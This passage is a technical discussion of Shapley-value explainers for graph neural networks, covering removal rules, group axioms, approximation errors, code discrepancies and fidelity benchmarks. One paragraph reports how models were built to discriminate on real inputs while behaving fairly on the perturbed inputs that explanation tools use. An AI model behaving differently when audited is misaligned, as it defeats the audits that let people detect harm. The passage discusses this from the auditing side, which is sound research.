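Computing Shapley values for a GNN requires someone to decide how to represent an absent node, and that decision defines the value function. A business partnership requires no such decision, because an absent partner simply stays away.

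Zero-filling is easy to apply, but its meaning depends on the features. If they encode an atom's element, a vector of zeros represents no element. If they are standardised, zero is the average value, so a zero-filled node looks typical instead of absent. Filling in average features may also fail to represent a real element, since the average over a dataset might be an atom that is 70% carbon and 10% nitrogen.

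Zero-filling causes a more serious problem for nodes whose features are already all zero. It leaves the input unchanged, so such a node is a dummy player for every GNN, however much its edges matter. In a social network where the only feature is how many messages each person has posted, someone who has posted nothing may be the only link between two groups. A GNN may rely on that link, but the person's Shapley value under zero-filling is always 0. Using edges as the players would reveal the GNN's reliance on the link.

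Deleting the node gives credit for its connections, but it also changes how the network processes the remaining nodes. In the common type of GNN layer that Yuan and colleagues use as their example, the weight of a message depends on how many neighbours the nodes at each end have, so deleting a neighbour changes the weights of other messages. With mean pooling, deleting 15 of 20 nodes raises each remaining node's share of the readout from 1/20 to 1/5. A node can get a non-zero score from these side effects even if the network doesn't use its features or the paths through it.

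A third option is to replace absent nodes with realistic values, based on what usually accompanies the nodes that are present. Suppose that in the data behind the five-node example, nodes 4 and 5 either both have their features or both lack them. When a coalition contains only one of them, a realistic rule fills in the other. If the rule leaves all other absent nodes blank, the coalition {3, 4} produces the 0.3 effect, because the rule restores node 5.

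The table gives the exact scores under each rule, first for single nodes and then for three candidate subgraphs treated as one player.

| Rule for absent nodes | Nodes 1 to 5 | {1, 2, 3} | {3, 4, 5} | {2, 3, 4} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-filling | 0.2, 0.2, 0.35, 0, 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Node deletion | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Realistic values | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

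The scores in each row satisfy all the axioms for that row's value function. Node 4's scores of 0 and 0.1 reflect its features and its place in the graph, and the new 0.05 is credit for what node 4 reveals about node 5. The first two rules rank {3, 4, 5} above {2, 3, 4}, but the third reverses that order.

Researchers disagree about whether node 4 should get credit as a clue to node 5. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that Shapley values can give irrelevant variables non-zero importance, which undermines their use in scientific discovery. Kumar and colleagues see merit on both sides. An auditor looking for discrimination may want to know that a model's inputs include a proxy for race, while someone studying what the model computes may not.

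Realistic replacement is also hard to carry out. Kumar and colleagues point out that it requires a separate probability distribution for each of the $2^d$ coalitions of $d$ features, so in practice one has to model the data as well as the network. For molecules, that would require a model that can complete any set of atoms into a plausible compound. Errors in that model would affect the explanation.

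The axioms are still useful once someone has chosen and stated a rule for handling absent nodes. Under zero-filling, a method that gives node 4 a score of 0.1 is not computing the Shapley value of that game, and neither is a method that gives it 0 under node deletion. Under any of the three rules, the axioms also exclude a method that gives node 4 the entire 0.9 or one whose scores add up to 2.4.

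### Graphs unlike the training data

The Shapley value depends on the network's output for every coalition of atoms. A 30-atom molecule has about a billion coalitions, and in all but one, some atoms are blanked or deleted, so the input can be very different from anything in the training data. For example, if the atoms form a chain and join the coalition in random order, the first two are neighbours in only one order out of 15. With node deletion, the network's input at that point would usually be two isolated atoms.

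Training shapes a network's behaviour on graphs like those in the training data but does little to constrain it on other graphs. Suppose a second network outputs 0.9 for the full path and 0 if any node is blank. If the training data contain no partly blank graphs, this network and the five-node network can make identical predictions on all the training data. Yet node 4 scores 0 in the five-node network and 0.18 in the second.

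Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and others exploited this gap by building models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic ones that a popular Shapley-based tool generates. As a result, the explanations looked fair. The trick does not depend on tabular data, so someone could train a GNN to recognise partly blank graphs and respond to them harmlessly.

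There is evidence that GNNs respond oddly to altered graphs even when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) examines explainers that look for a small change to a graph that would alter its predicted class. In one test, the network has to tell trees, which have no cycles, from graphs that contain one. Deleting edges from a tree can never create a cycle, yet some explainers found altered graphs that the network classified as cyclic although they still resembled trees. The network was reacting to the graphs' unfamiliarity, not to a cycle. The paper's own method, XPlore, can do more than delete edges, and its altered graphs resembled real cyclic ones much more closely, though the effect did not disappear completely.

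GStarX's selection of nitro oxygens without their nitrogens may be another case, because it relied on the network's output for isolated oxygens, and no training molecule consists only of these. This evidence shows that removal can produce misleading outputs, but not how far they shift a Shapley value, which averages over many coalitions.

Bui and colleagues offer the Myerson value as a partial solution, since it keeps scattered atoms out of the calculation. But a connected piece can be just as unlike the training data. Half a benzene ring is connected, yet most networks trained on real molecules will have had no examples of one on its own.

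*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trains a second GNN on graphs whose edge weights are drawn at random from a distribution based on a first explanation, so that partial graphs resemble its training data. The second network should then give more sensible outputs for subgraphs. But an explanation based on those outputs describes the original network only if both networks rely on the same parts of the graph.

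One could also accept the strange outputs as facts about the GNN. If a failed sensor in a water network would read zero, an engineer who wants to know how the GNN will behave after a failure has good reason to test it with that sensor's readings set to zero, but a chemist has less reason to care how a GNN responds to molecules with blank atoms.

Switching to another kind of explainer rarely avoids the choice of a removal rule. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that many methods that select a set of features, without scoring each one, also work by removing features and observing the model's output. These methods satisfy counterparts of symmetry and dummy but apparently not of efficiency or additivity, and their axioms do not single out one method. Fidelity, the usual measure of an explanation's quality, also requires a removal rule. Gradients don't require one, but they describe the effect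 of very small changes to a feature, and removing an atom is not a small change.

The most practical response is to state the removal rule and repeat the calculation with another. In the five-node example, {1, 2, 3} has the highest score of the three candidates under all three rules, so the choice of rule doesn't affect the explanation. The order of the other two depends on the rule, so anyone reporting a runner-up would have to explain why one rule suited the question better.

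## Whether the axioms hold for the scores that are compared

Once someone has chosen how to represent absent nodes, the axioms determine a unique score for each player in the resulting game. But a search for the best subgraph compares scores from many games, and it usually estimates each score from a small sample of coalitions near the candidate. Shapley's theorem doesn't cover comparisons between games, and the estimates can break the axioms even within one game.

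### A separate game for each candidate

To score {1, 2} in the five-node example, SubgraphX sets up a game with the players {1, 2}, 3, 4 and 5. Their exact scores are 0.3, 0.45, 0 and 0.15, which add up to 0.9 as efficiency requires. To score {3, 4, 5}, it uses another game with the players {3, 4, 5}, 1 and 2, whose scores are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. These also add up to 0.9. But the search compares the 0.3 from the first game with the 0.5 from the second. These two scores add up to only 0.8, although every node is in exactly one of the two candidates.

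Merging both candidates in the same game would restore the total but change one of the scores. The score of {1, 2} would stay at 0.3, but {3, 4, 5} would get 0.6, because it would split the 0.6 effect with one other player instead of two. A candidate's score therefore depends on whether the other candidate is merged too.

Flores, Molina and Tejada (2018) note in *The Shapley Group Value* that the merged game is different for every group of two or more players. They still compare groups by their merged-player scores, to help an outside decision maker choose the best group. In one example, a police force can neutralise only a few members of a terrorist network. They argue that the members with the highest individual scores need not form the best group, and that a group's value on its own covers only the case where nobody else takes part.

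A similar argument supports SubgraphX. Every merged-player score measures how much the candidate adds on average when each node outside it is present with the same probability, which is drawn at random between 0 and 1. Comparing candidates is reasonable because they all undergo this same test, not because of the efficiency axiom.

Efficiency can hold across rival candidates only if each candidate's score is the sum of its nodes' scores. Suppose the scores had to add up to 0.9 for every way of dividing the five-node graph into candidates. If the graph is divided into {1, 2} and the single nodes 3, 4 and 5, whose Shapley values add up to 0.5, then {1, 2} has to score 0.4. The separate scores of nodes 1 and 2 also add up to 0.4. The same reasoning applies to any candidate.

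### Axioms for groups

Game theorists have looked for other axioms that could apply to groups. Kępczyński and Skibski credit Marichal and colleagues with first proposing the merged-player score, under the name generalized Shapley value. They compare it with the sum of the members' Shapley values and with their own Union Shapley value, and show that all three satisfy five axioms:

- **Linearity.** The condition for single players carries over unchanged to groups.
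- **Symmetry.** Renaming the players doesn't change any group's score.
- **Dummy player.** If a player always adds exactly its own value, adding it to a group raises the group's score by that value.
- **Null player out.** Removing a player that never adds anything leaves the scores of all other groups unchanged.
- **Weak monotonicity.** If no dividend is negative, no group has a negative score.

The third axiom does relate the scores of rival candidates. Node 4 never adds anything under zero-filling, so the axiom requires {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 3, 4} to have the same score, and both score 0.75.

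But many different rules satisfy the five axioms. Kępczyński and Skibski prove that a rule satisfies them exactly when it gives each group a fixed, non-negative share of every dividend. The share can depend only on how many players the dividend involves and how many of them are in the group, and a single player must get all of its own dividend. Scoring a candidate by the network's output for it alone is one such rule. It counts a dividend in full if the candidate contains all the players involved and ignores it otherwise. The axioms therefore allow a score that Yuan and colleagues rejected for missing interactions with the rest of the graph.

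A sixth axiom, singleton-efficiency, requires the scores of single players to add up to the full output. This rules out the output alone as a score and gives every single player its Shapley value. One more axiom is needed to determine the scores of larger groups. Kępczyński and Skibski use a different one for each rule: Dummy Coalition for the merged-player score, Group Proportionality for the sum, and Group Equality for the Union Shapley value. The Shapley value, though unique for single players, therefore has at least three reasonable extensions to groups.

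Some of the axioms in this literature come close to assuming the conclusion they are meant to support. Flores and colleagues consider a property for games in which all $n$ players are needed to produce a value of 1. It requires a group of $c$ players to score $1/(n-c+1)$, which is the merged-player weight. Someone who doubts that a subgraph should count as one player has no independent reason to accept this property.

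The table shows how the three rules score the two rival candidates and the whole graph.

| Candidate | Merged-player score | Sum of node scores | Union Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| {3, 4, 5} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Total of these two | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Whole graph | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 |

The Union Shapley value has an advantage here because all its scores come from the same game. It starts from the game's potential, which is the sum of all dividends, each divided by the number of players involved. For the five-node example, the potential is 0.6/3 + 0.3/2 = 0.35. A group's score is the amount by which the potential falls when the group leaves. Kępczyński and Skibski prove that the Union Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies singleton-efficiency and has such a potential.

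The disadvantage is that scores for groups are no longer in the units of the prediction. The whole graph scores 0.35, although it raises the output by 0.9. The rule therefore violates what Flores and colleagues call coherence, which the merged-player score satisfies. Coherence requires the score of the whole set of players to equal the sum of its members' individual scores.

The Union Shapley value also ranks groups differently from merging. In an example from Kępczyński and Skibski, players 1 and 2 together produce one unit, players 3, 4 and 5 together produce another, and the task is to pick two players. Merging gives {1, 2} a score of 1 and {1, 3} a score of 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, so {1, 2} ranks higher. The Union Shapley value gives them 1/2 and 5/6, which reverses the order.

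They defend the second choice with the core, the set of payments under which every coalition gets at least what it could earn by itself. Paying one unit each to players 1 and 3 meets this condition, but paying the two units to players 1 and 2 does not, because players 3, 4 and 5 would get nothing although they could earn one unit together. The condition makes sense for payments, but an explanation containing only players 1 and 3 would produce nothing by itself, so someone who wants to show a complete motif should prefer {1, 2}.

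### When a group and its members disagree

The merged-player score can also conflict with the scores of the nodes inside the candidate. As with the benzene ring, a candidate that contains several but not all of the nodes behind a positive effect scores less than the sum of its nodes' separate scores. For example, {2, 3, 4} scores 0.45, while its nodes' scores sum to 0.55.

With negative dividends, merging players can raise their combined score. In Shapley's glove game, the two owners of right gloves score 1/6 each, or 1/3 together, because either of them can complete a pair with the only left glove. If they merge into one player, they score 1/2, because the left glove's owner can no longer make a pair without them. The parts of a molecule would have the same scores if the network's prediction required a ring and at least one of two nitro groups.

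Flores and colleagues study the same difference as the profitability of forming a group. Because of this difference, a picture that colours each atom by its Shapley value can't be used to check a subgraph's score. Even when both calculations are exact, an atom can have a high score while the subgraph around it scores less than the sum of its atoms' scores. Reporting the subgraph's score alongside that sum would at least let readers see that the subgraph includes only some of the atoms that produce a joint effect.

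### The size limit sets the length

If adding a node never lowers the network's output, enlarging a candidate never lowers its exact merged-player score. For any random background in the test described above, enlarging the candidate can only add nodes to the run that includes it, so that output can't fall. It can only remove nodes from the run that leaves the candidate out, so that output can't rise. The difference between the two outputs therefore can't shrink. Games with only non-negative dividends are a special case, but the argument also covers two nitro groups that can stand in for each other, whose joint dividend is negative.

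In the five-node example, the best connected candidate for each size limit is as follows.

| Maximum number of nodes | Best candidate | Merged-player score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {3} | 0.35 |
| 2 | {2, 3} | 0.45 |
| 3 | {1, 2, 3} | 0.75 |
| 4 | {1, 2, 3}, tied with {1, 2, 3, 4} | 0.75 |
| 5 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | 0.9 |

Without a size limit, the best explanation is the whole graph. The axioms don't imply that the explanation should stop at {1, 2, 3}, although most people who saw the table would probably stop there because the next node adds nothing.

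One could subtract a fixed penalty for each node instead of setting a limit. With a penalty of 0.1, {1, 2, 3} has the highest net score, 0.45, compared with 0.4 for the whole graph. With a penalty of 0.05, the whole graph scores higher, 0.65 compared with 0.6. The order changes at a penalty of 0.075, and the axioms don't determine whether the penalty should be above or below that value. The table is more informative than either choice because it shows how much each additional node contributes.

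The limit matters less when some nodes count against the prediction. If the network subtracted 0.2 whenever node 4 was present, the whole graph would score 0.7 and {1, 2, 3} would still score 0.75, so including every node would no longer give the highest score.

The released software has a default for this choice. DIG stops pruning at five nodes and DGL at three, so the same network and molecule will usually produce a five-atom explanation in DIG and a three-atom explanation in DGL. With its default settings, DIG can return a three-atom nitro group only if pruning an atom splits a larger piece and leaves the group by itself.

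### Leaving out distant nodes

The scores so far have been exact. In a network with $L$ layers, SubgraphX allows only nodes within $L$ hops of the candidate in coalitions, although joint effects can span up to $2L$ hops. The resulting error depends on how the program treats nodes beyond the limit. In every run, the pseudocode from Yuan and colleagues sets these nodes' features to zero, but a program could instead always keep them. In the one-layer example, the exact score of {1, 2, 3} is 0.75. The score becomes 0.6 if node 5 is always absent and 0.9 if node 5 is always present.

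The error can change the ranking. The exact score of {3, 4, 5} is 0.5, but it falls to 0.3 if node 1 is always absent. {2, 3, 4} keeps its exact score of 0.45 because every other node is within one hop, so it moves ahead of {3, 4, 5}. When nodes outside the hop limit are always absent, the limit favours candidates in the middle of the graph, which have neighbours on all sides.

Applying the same limit to single nodes shows what happens to the axioms.

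| Node | Exact score | Outside nodes always absent | Outside nodes always present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Neither total matches the output of 0.9, so efficiency fails. Symmetry also fails, because nodes 1 and 2 are interchangeable but have different scores. Node 2 is within one hop of both its partners in the 0.6 effect, while node 1 is within one hop of only one. Node 3 takes part in both effects but scores 0 when the outside nodes are absent.

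SAME also uses this approximation, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge in its limitations paragraph that the fairness axioms "no longer hold" under it. They claim the opposite in the heading of their earlier section on the scoring method.

Their admission is slightly too broad, because a node that never changes the output still scores zero. Node 4 does, since it adds nothing to the coalitions that remain. Monotonicity also holds for two networks with the same number of layers, since both use the same neighbourhood, but it can fail if the depths differ. For example, adding a second layer that passes every vector on unchanged would not change any output, but it would raise node 1's score from 0 to 0.2 when outside nodes are absent.

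### How large the error can be

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Shapley*, prove a bound that also works for this problem, although they study a different one. They want to know how much each training example contributes to a model's performance on a test case, and they save work by ignoring examples with little influence on that case. If an outside player $u$ can change the marginal contribution of player $z$ by at most $\ell_z(u)$, and these changes at most add up, then leaving out all the outside players changes the score of $z$ by at most

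$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{u\ \text{outside}} \ell_z(u)$$

The bound includes a factor of one half because an outside player affects $z$ only if it joins first, which happens in half of all orders. For {1, 2, 3}, node 5 can change the marginal contribution by 0.3, so the bound is 0.15, which equals the error when node 5 is always absent. For {3, 4, 5}, node 1 can change the marginal contribution by 0.6, so the bound is 0.3, while the actual error is 0.2.

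Yang and colleagues also show that symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity hold in their setting, and that efficiency holds only for the reduced game. They fix one set of influential players for each test case and use it for every player, whereas SubgraphX draws a new neighbourhood around each candidate, which is why interchangeable nodes could get different scores in the table.

An older bound comes from Chen and colleagues, whose L-Shapley method scores a word or pixel using only its near neighbours. Their example is the review "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The importance of "not" depends mostly on the two adjectives, so words further away should matter less.

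The theorem requires that the feature depend only weakly on features outside its neighbourhood, given some of the features inside it. It must also depend on them only weakly once the model's output is known. The measure of dependence is a version of mutual information, which is zero for independent variables and grows as one variable becomes more informative about the other. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest dependence under either condition, the expected error of the score is at most $4\varepsilon$.

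The second condition deals with joint effects. Suppose two distant features are independent, and a model outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. If the output is 0 and one feature is present, the other must be absent, so the features are dependent given the output. $\varepsilon$ is then large, and the bound correctly does not guarantee that the distant feature can be ignored.

This theorem gives SubgraphX only limited support. It concerns single features and uses the logarithm of the predicted probability as the value. It also bounds the average error over many inputs, so the error for a particular molecule can be larger. The number of layers in a GNN doesn't make $\varepsilon$ small either. In the five-node network, for example, nodes 3 and 5 are two hops apart and jointly produce a third of the output.

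A wider limit would solve the problem for some networks. If the readout is linear and the game uses the class score before the softmax, no joint effect includes two nodes more than $2L$ hops apart. Extending the neighbourhood to $2L$ hops therefore gives exact scores, whether the nodes beyond it are present or absent. In the five-node example, two hops from {1, 2, 3} are enough to include node 5.

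The wider neighbourhood need not take more computation. Each draw runs the network on the whole graph, so ignoring distant players saves no runs unless it also allows a smaller sample. Yuan and colleagues report that SubgraphX took 77.8 seconds per molecule on 50 BBBP molecules, while a version without the limit took 865.4 seconds. But they used 100 draws per score for SubgraphX and 1,000 for the other version, and this tenfold difference accounts for most of the roughly elevenfold difference in time.

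The three-hop limit did little practical harm in this test, where the explanations had a fidelity of 0.55 with the limit and 0.53 without it. The molecules had only about 25 atoms, so the test is weaker evidence about long chains or large networks, where the limit excludes most nodes.

### What the released code computes

The published software doesn't follow the pseudocode. In DGL, nodes beyond the limit keep their features in every run. The neighbourhood is also one hop smaller than described, because the code expands it one time fewer than the number of message-passing layers, which is the value specified in the documentation.

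For a network with one layer, the code doesn't expand the neighbourhood, so the candidate is the only player and every other node is always present. The supposed Shapley value becomes the drop in the output when the candidate is removed from the full graph, one of the simple scores that the Shapley value was meant to replace. The table compares the versions for the five-node example, ignoring the softmax that DGL applies.

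| Candidate | Exact score | One hop, outside nodes absent (paper) | One hop, outside nodes present | DGL's code, set to one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| {3, 4, 5} | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| {2, 3, 4} | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

With the last method, all three candidates tie because each contains node 3, and removing node 3 destroys both joint effects. A user can get the intended one-hop neighbourhood by entering one more layer than the network actually has.

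DIG sets the radius to 4 by default, regardless of the network's depth. It keeps its scoring functions in a separate file, and the *Github release* of EiX-GNN, another GNN explainer, includes a file with the same function names, apparently copied from DIG. In that file, a radius of 4 covers three hops, and the nodes beyond them stay present. If DIG works the same way, its default matches the three-layer networks in the original experiments, but would be too small for deeper networks unless the user changed it.

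Keeping distant nodes present lets the network run on graphs closer to its training data and preserves the correct order of the three candidates in the five-node example. But the scores no longer start from a blank graph. In the game for {1, 2, 3}, only node 5 has its features in the starting graph, and each candidate can have a different starting graph.

HeteroSubgraphX, the DGL version for graphs with several types of nodes, has a more serious discrepancy. Its code includes the candidate's features in the run that should exclude them and removes them in the run that should include them. The difference between the two runs therefore has the wrong sign, and the search favours subgraphs that raise the predicted probability least or even lower it. Users of this version should check the sign before interpreting its explanations.

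This doesn't affect Shapley's theorem, but it matters when comparing explainers. Two researchers can both report results for "SubgraphX" but use different neighbourhoods, treatments of outside nodes and size limits. To make their scores reproducible, they would need to state these settings and the version of the code.

### How the coalitions are drawn

SubgraphX averages over a sample of coalitions, but the pseudocode from Yuan and colleagues doesn't specify the probability of drawing each one. Those probabilities determine what the average estimates.

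DGL's ordinary version and the file in EiX-GNN both shuffle the players, which gives the Shapley value. An equally natural-looking alternative is to flip a fair coin for each outside node, which makes all coalitions equally likely. This gives the plain average of marginal contributions, the Banzhaf value, which does not satisfy the efficiency axiom.

For {3, 4, 5}, the two outside nodes both come before the candidate in a third of all orders. If a coin flip decides whether each node is present, both are present only a quarter of the time. This lowers the candidate's share of the 0.6 effect from 0.2 to 0.15, and its score from 0.5 to 0.45. The subgraph {2, 3, 4} scores 0.45 under both methods, so the two subgraphs would tie under coin flips.

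The difference grows with the number of these nodes a candidate lacks. If a candidate contains $q$ of the $t$ nodes that produce an effect, its Banzhaf share is $1/2^{t-q}$ and its Shapley share is $1/(t-q+1)$. A single carbon from the six-carbon benzene ring gets 1/32 instead of 1/6. A candidate with five of the carbons gets 1/2 under either rule.

In larger graphs, coin flips also produce a narrower range of coalition sizes. With 24 outside nodes, random orders make every size from 0 to 24 equally likely, so 56% of the draws have at most 6 or at least 18 outside nodes present. With coin flips, only about 2% do, so the candidate is almost never tested nearly alone or in a nearly complete graph, the two cases readers of an explanation are most likely to have in mind.

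HeteroSubgraphX falls between the two methods. It shuffles each type of node separately, so the number of nodes present from one type is independent of the number from another. If there is one outside node of each of two types, each of the four coalitions has a probability of 1/4. These are the Banzhaf weights, although each shuffle follows the Shapley rule.

### Noise and the highest score

Even with the right weights, an average of 100 draws is an estimate, with a standard error equal to the standard deviation of the marginal contributions divided by $\sqrt{100} = 10$. Contributions to a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 1 and the standard error is at most 0.1. If the candidate never lowers the probability, this bound falls to 0.05.

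In the five-node example, the standard errors with 100 draws per candidate are 0.015 for {1, 2, 3}, 0.028 for {3, 4, 5} and 0.038 for {2, 3, 4}. The search would almost always rank {1, 2, 3} first. But the exact scores of the other two differ by only 0.05, so independent samples would put them in the wrong order about 14% of the time. Reducing that to 1% would take about 480 draws per candidate.

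For {1, 2, 3}, the error from ignoring node 5 is ten times the standard error, so more samples would mostly give a more precise estimate of the wrong value. For {2, 3, 4}, the neighbourhood is complete, so sampling is the only source of error. Reporting only the standard error can therefore make an explainer seem far more accurate than it is.

Chen and colleagues warn that sampled Shapley values can have high variance when the number of model runs is limited. Akkas and Azad (2024), who developed GNNShap, criticise earlier Shapley-based GNN explainers for relying on limited samples.

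Searching makes the problem worse, because SubgraphX returns the candidate with the highest estimate, which is likely to be one whose sample happened to give too high a score. Suppose 100 candidates all have an exact score of 0.5, and their estimates have independent, roughly normal errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.04. The highest estimate will be about 0.6 on average, which is a fifth too high, and chance alone will determine which candidate is returned.

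These errors also affect the search while it is running. The rule for choosing the next step uses the estimates, so a candidate whose estimate is too high by chance gets more visits. Both DIG and DGL store a candidate's first non-zero estimate and reuse it whenever the search returns to that candidate. This saves time, but it means that further visits never correct the estimate.

A simple remedy is to rescore the ten best candidates at the end with new samples. With 1,000 draws each, this takes 20,000 runs of the network, about as many as SubgraphX uses to score the possible steps from eight states. The second round cuts the standard error by a factor of about three. Choosing the highest of the ten new scores would still slightly favour candidates whose scores are too high by chance, so the reported score should come from another sample drawn after the choice. If several candidates remain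 within the margin of error, the explainer should show them all, since the estimates don't reliably separate them.

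## Whether Shapley-scored subgraphs do better in tests

SubgraphX and SAME return the candidates with the highest estimated scores. These estimates are noisy and cover only part of the graph, but the explanations may still be good. Most experiments test this by removing the explanation from the graph, or keeping only the explanation, and running the network again. The Shapley calculation includes the same runs, so these experiments don't test the score independently.

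### Fidelity, inverse fidelity and sparsity

Fidelity is the drop in the predicted probability when the explanation is removed. Inverse fidelity is the drop in that probability when only the explanation is kept. Sparsity is the share of nodes that the explanation leaves out.

$$\mathrm{Fid}(C) = v(N) - v(N \setminus C), \qquad \mathrm{Inv}(C) = v(N) - v(C), \qquad \mathrm{Sparsity}(C) = 1 - \frac{|C|}{|N|}$$

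Researchers average each measure over many graphs. High fidelity means the prediction depends on the explanation, and low inverse fidelity means the explanation is enough by itself to produce the prediction. Larger explanations tend to do better on both, so comparisons are fair only at similar sparsity. Yuan et al. and *FSX* both describe sparsity as the share of the graph that the explanation selects, but their formulas give the share it leaves out.

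The table shows the measures for the five-node example with zero-filling.

| Explanation | Merged-player score | Fidelity | Inverse fidelity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {3} | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| {1, 2} | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| {2, 3, 4} | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| {3, 4, 5} | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Node 3 alone and {1, 2, 3} both reach the maximum fidelity of 0.9, because both of the network's joint effects need node 3. Fidelity therefore can't distinguish a complete motif from one indispensable node. Their inverse fidelities do differ, at 0.9 for node 3 and 0.3 for {1, 2, 3}. Fidelity also fails to identify motifs that can replace each other. If either of two nitro groups is enough for an output of 1, removing one doesn't change the output, so a complete nitro group has a fidelity of 0. Its inverse fidelity is also 0, which is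 the best possible result if the output can't exceed 1.

Fidelity is one of the marginal contributions that make up the merged-player score. If $r$ nodes lie outside the candidate, the candidate joins last in a fraction $1/(r+1)$ of all orders, and what it adds then is its fidelity. It joins first equally often, and what it adds then is $v(C) - v(\emptyset)$, which depends on its inverse fidelity:

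$$\phi(C) = \frac{\mathrm{Fid}(C) + \big(v(N) - v(\emptyset) - \mathrm{Inv}(C)\big)}{r+1} + \text{contributions to all other coalitions}$$

For {1, 2, 3}, joining first and joining last together contribute (0.9 + 0.6)/3 = 0.5 to the score of 0.75. In a 30-atom molecule with a six-atom candidate, each has a weight of only 4%. But a candidate that does well when it joins first or last often does well in similar coalitions too, so some agreement between the score and fidelity is built in.

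Picking the highest-fidelity subgraph from all the candidates would always give fidelity at least as high as a search that used Shapley values. High fidelity is therefore weak evidence for using Shapley values in particular, and fidelity below the maximum is weak evidence against using them.

### The original results

Five datasets recur in these tests. MUTAG and BBBP contain molecules, and Graph-SST2 contains sentences. The other two, BA-2Motifs and BA-Shapes, are synthetic. Their graphs are made by attaching small motifs to a Barabási–Albert graph, a random graph that grows by linking new nodes mostly to nodes that already have many links. Each of the 1,000 graphs in BA-2Motifs contains either a five-node "house" (a square with a triangular roof) or a five-node ring, and the network predicts which. BA-Shapes is a single graph of 700 nodes, and the network predicts whether each node belongs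 to a house and, if so, whether it is at the top, middle or bottom. All nodes in these two datasets have the same features, so the class depends only on the edges.

Yuan and colleagues compared SubgraphX with GNNExplainer, which learns new edge and feature weights for each prediction, and PGExplainer, which trains one model to predict the important edges of any graph. Their results for 50 BBBP molecules, with about 25 atoms each, were as follows.

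| Method | Time per molecule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 77.8 s | 0.55 |
| SubgraphX without the hop limit | 865.4 s | 0.53 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 s | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 0.18 |

SubgraphX's fidelity is about three times that of the two older methods, which makes it about 200% higher, not 300% higher as reported.

Part of this gap may come from how the older methods' output was converted from edges to nodes. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer select edges, and the test removes every node that touches a selected edge. Six nodes are enough for five edges in a chain but only three separate edges, so a method that selects scattered edges can keep fewer of them under the same limit on nodes.

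The size limit also affects the results, so a fidelity of 0.55 or 0.66 means little without the size of the explanations. In another test on 50 BBBP molecules, Yuan and colleagues allowed up to 14 atoms, more than half of an average molecule, and SubgraphX reached a fidelity of 0.66. Pruning the nodes with the most neighbours first reduced the time from 107 to 22 seconds and the fidelity to 0.61.

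The most relevant comparison is between SubgraphX, which scores subgraphs by Shapley value, and a version that keeps the tree search but scores each candidate by the network's output for that candidate alone. Yuan and colleagues tested both in six experiments, with two types of network for MUTAG and one for each of the other four datasets. At the same sparsity, SubgraphX had clearly higher fidelity than all the other methods in five of the experiments, and slightly lower fidelity than PGExplainer in the sixth, on BA-Shapes.

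The example pictures show a smaller difference. On MUTAG, the search guided by the raw output also found the key subgraphs but included several extra edges. On a favourable film review, both searches found phrases such as "makes old story new".

This comparison holds the search fixed, so it isolates the effect of the score. But the candidate with the highest raw output also has the lowest inverse fidelity, at least when both use the same rule for absent nodes. Yuan and colleagues therefore tested the raw-output version on a measure that raw output doesn't reflect and that the Shapley value partly includes. Their result shows that considering more coalitions helps find parts the network needs, but not that the Shapley value finds parts that are better at producing the prediction by themselves.

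### High fidelity without the lowest inverse fidelity

Ye and colleagues report both measures for SAME, averaged over sparsities from 0.5 to 0.8. Their datasets include Graph-SST5, which has five sentence classes instead of two. The table gives their results for the three methods based on cooperative games. They rank lower inverse fidelity as better. They don't report GStarX results for BA-Shapes.

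| Dataset | Fidelity: SubgraphX | GStarX | SAME | Inverse fidelity: SubgraphX | GStarX | SAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 0.433 | 0.117 | 0.489 | −0.010 | 0.061 | 0.007 |
| MUTAG | 0.379 | 0.656 | 0.702 | −0.053 | −0.124 | −0.095 |
| Graph-SST2 | 0.262 | 0.183 | 0.373 | −0.008 | −0.072 | −0.058 |
| Graph-SST5 | 0.283 | 0.186 | 0.393 | −0.022 | −0.140 | −0.039 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.493 | 0.476 | 0.549 | 0.094 | 0.413 | 0.143 |
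| BA-Shapes | 0.181 | – | 0.214 | 0.022 | – | 0.119 |

SAME has the highest fidelity on all six datasets, but its lead over GStarX on MUTAG is smaller than either method's standard deviation, and its lead over SubgraphX on BBBP is smaller than SubgraphX's standard deviation. SAME ranks second on five datasets for inverse fidelity, where lower is better. It ranks last on the sixth, BA-Shapes, where GNN-LRP, a method that traces the prediction back through the network's layers, does best.

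Many of the inverse fidelities are negative, meaning the network gives the predicted class a higher probability on the explanation alone than on the full graph. Ranking the lowest value first therefore favors explanations that leave out evidence against the prediction. If the explanation is meant to reproduce the network's output, values closer to zero are better. By that standard, SAME has the best average in the table on BBBP, and SubgraphX has the best on MUTAG and both sentence datasets.

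SAME was also 3 to 27 times faster than SubgraphX. On MUTAG, for example, it took 5.7 seconds per molecule and SubgraphX took 151.8.

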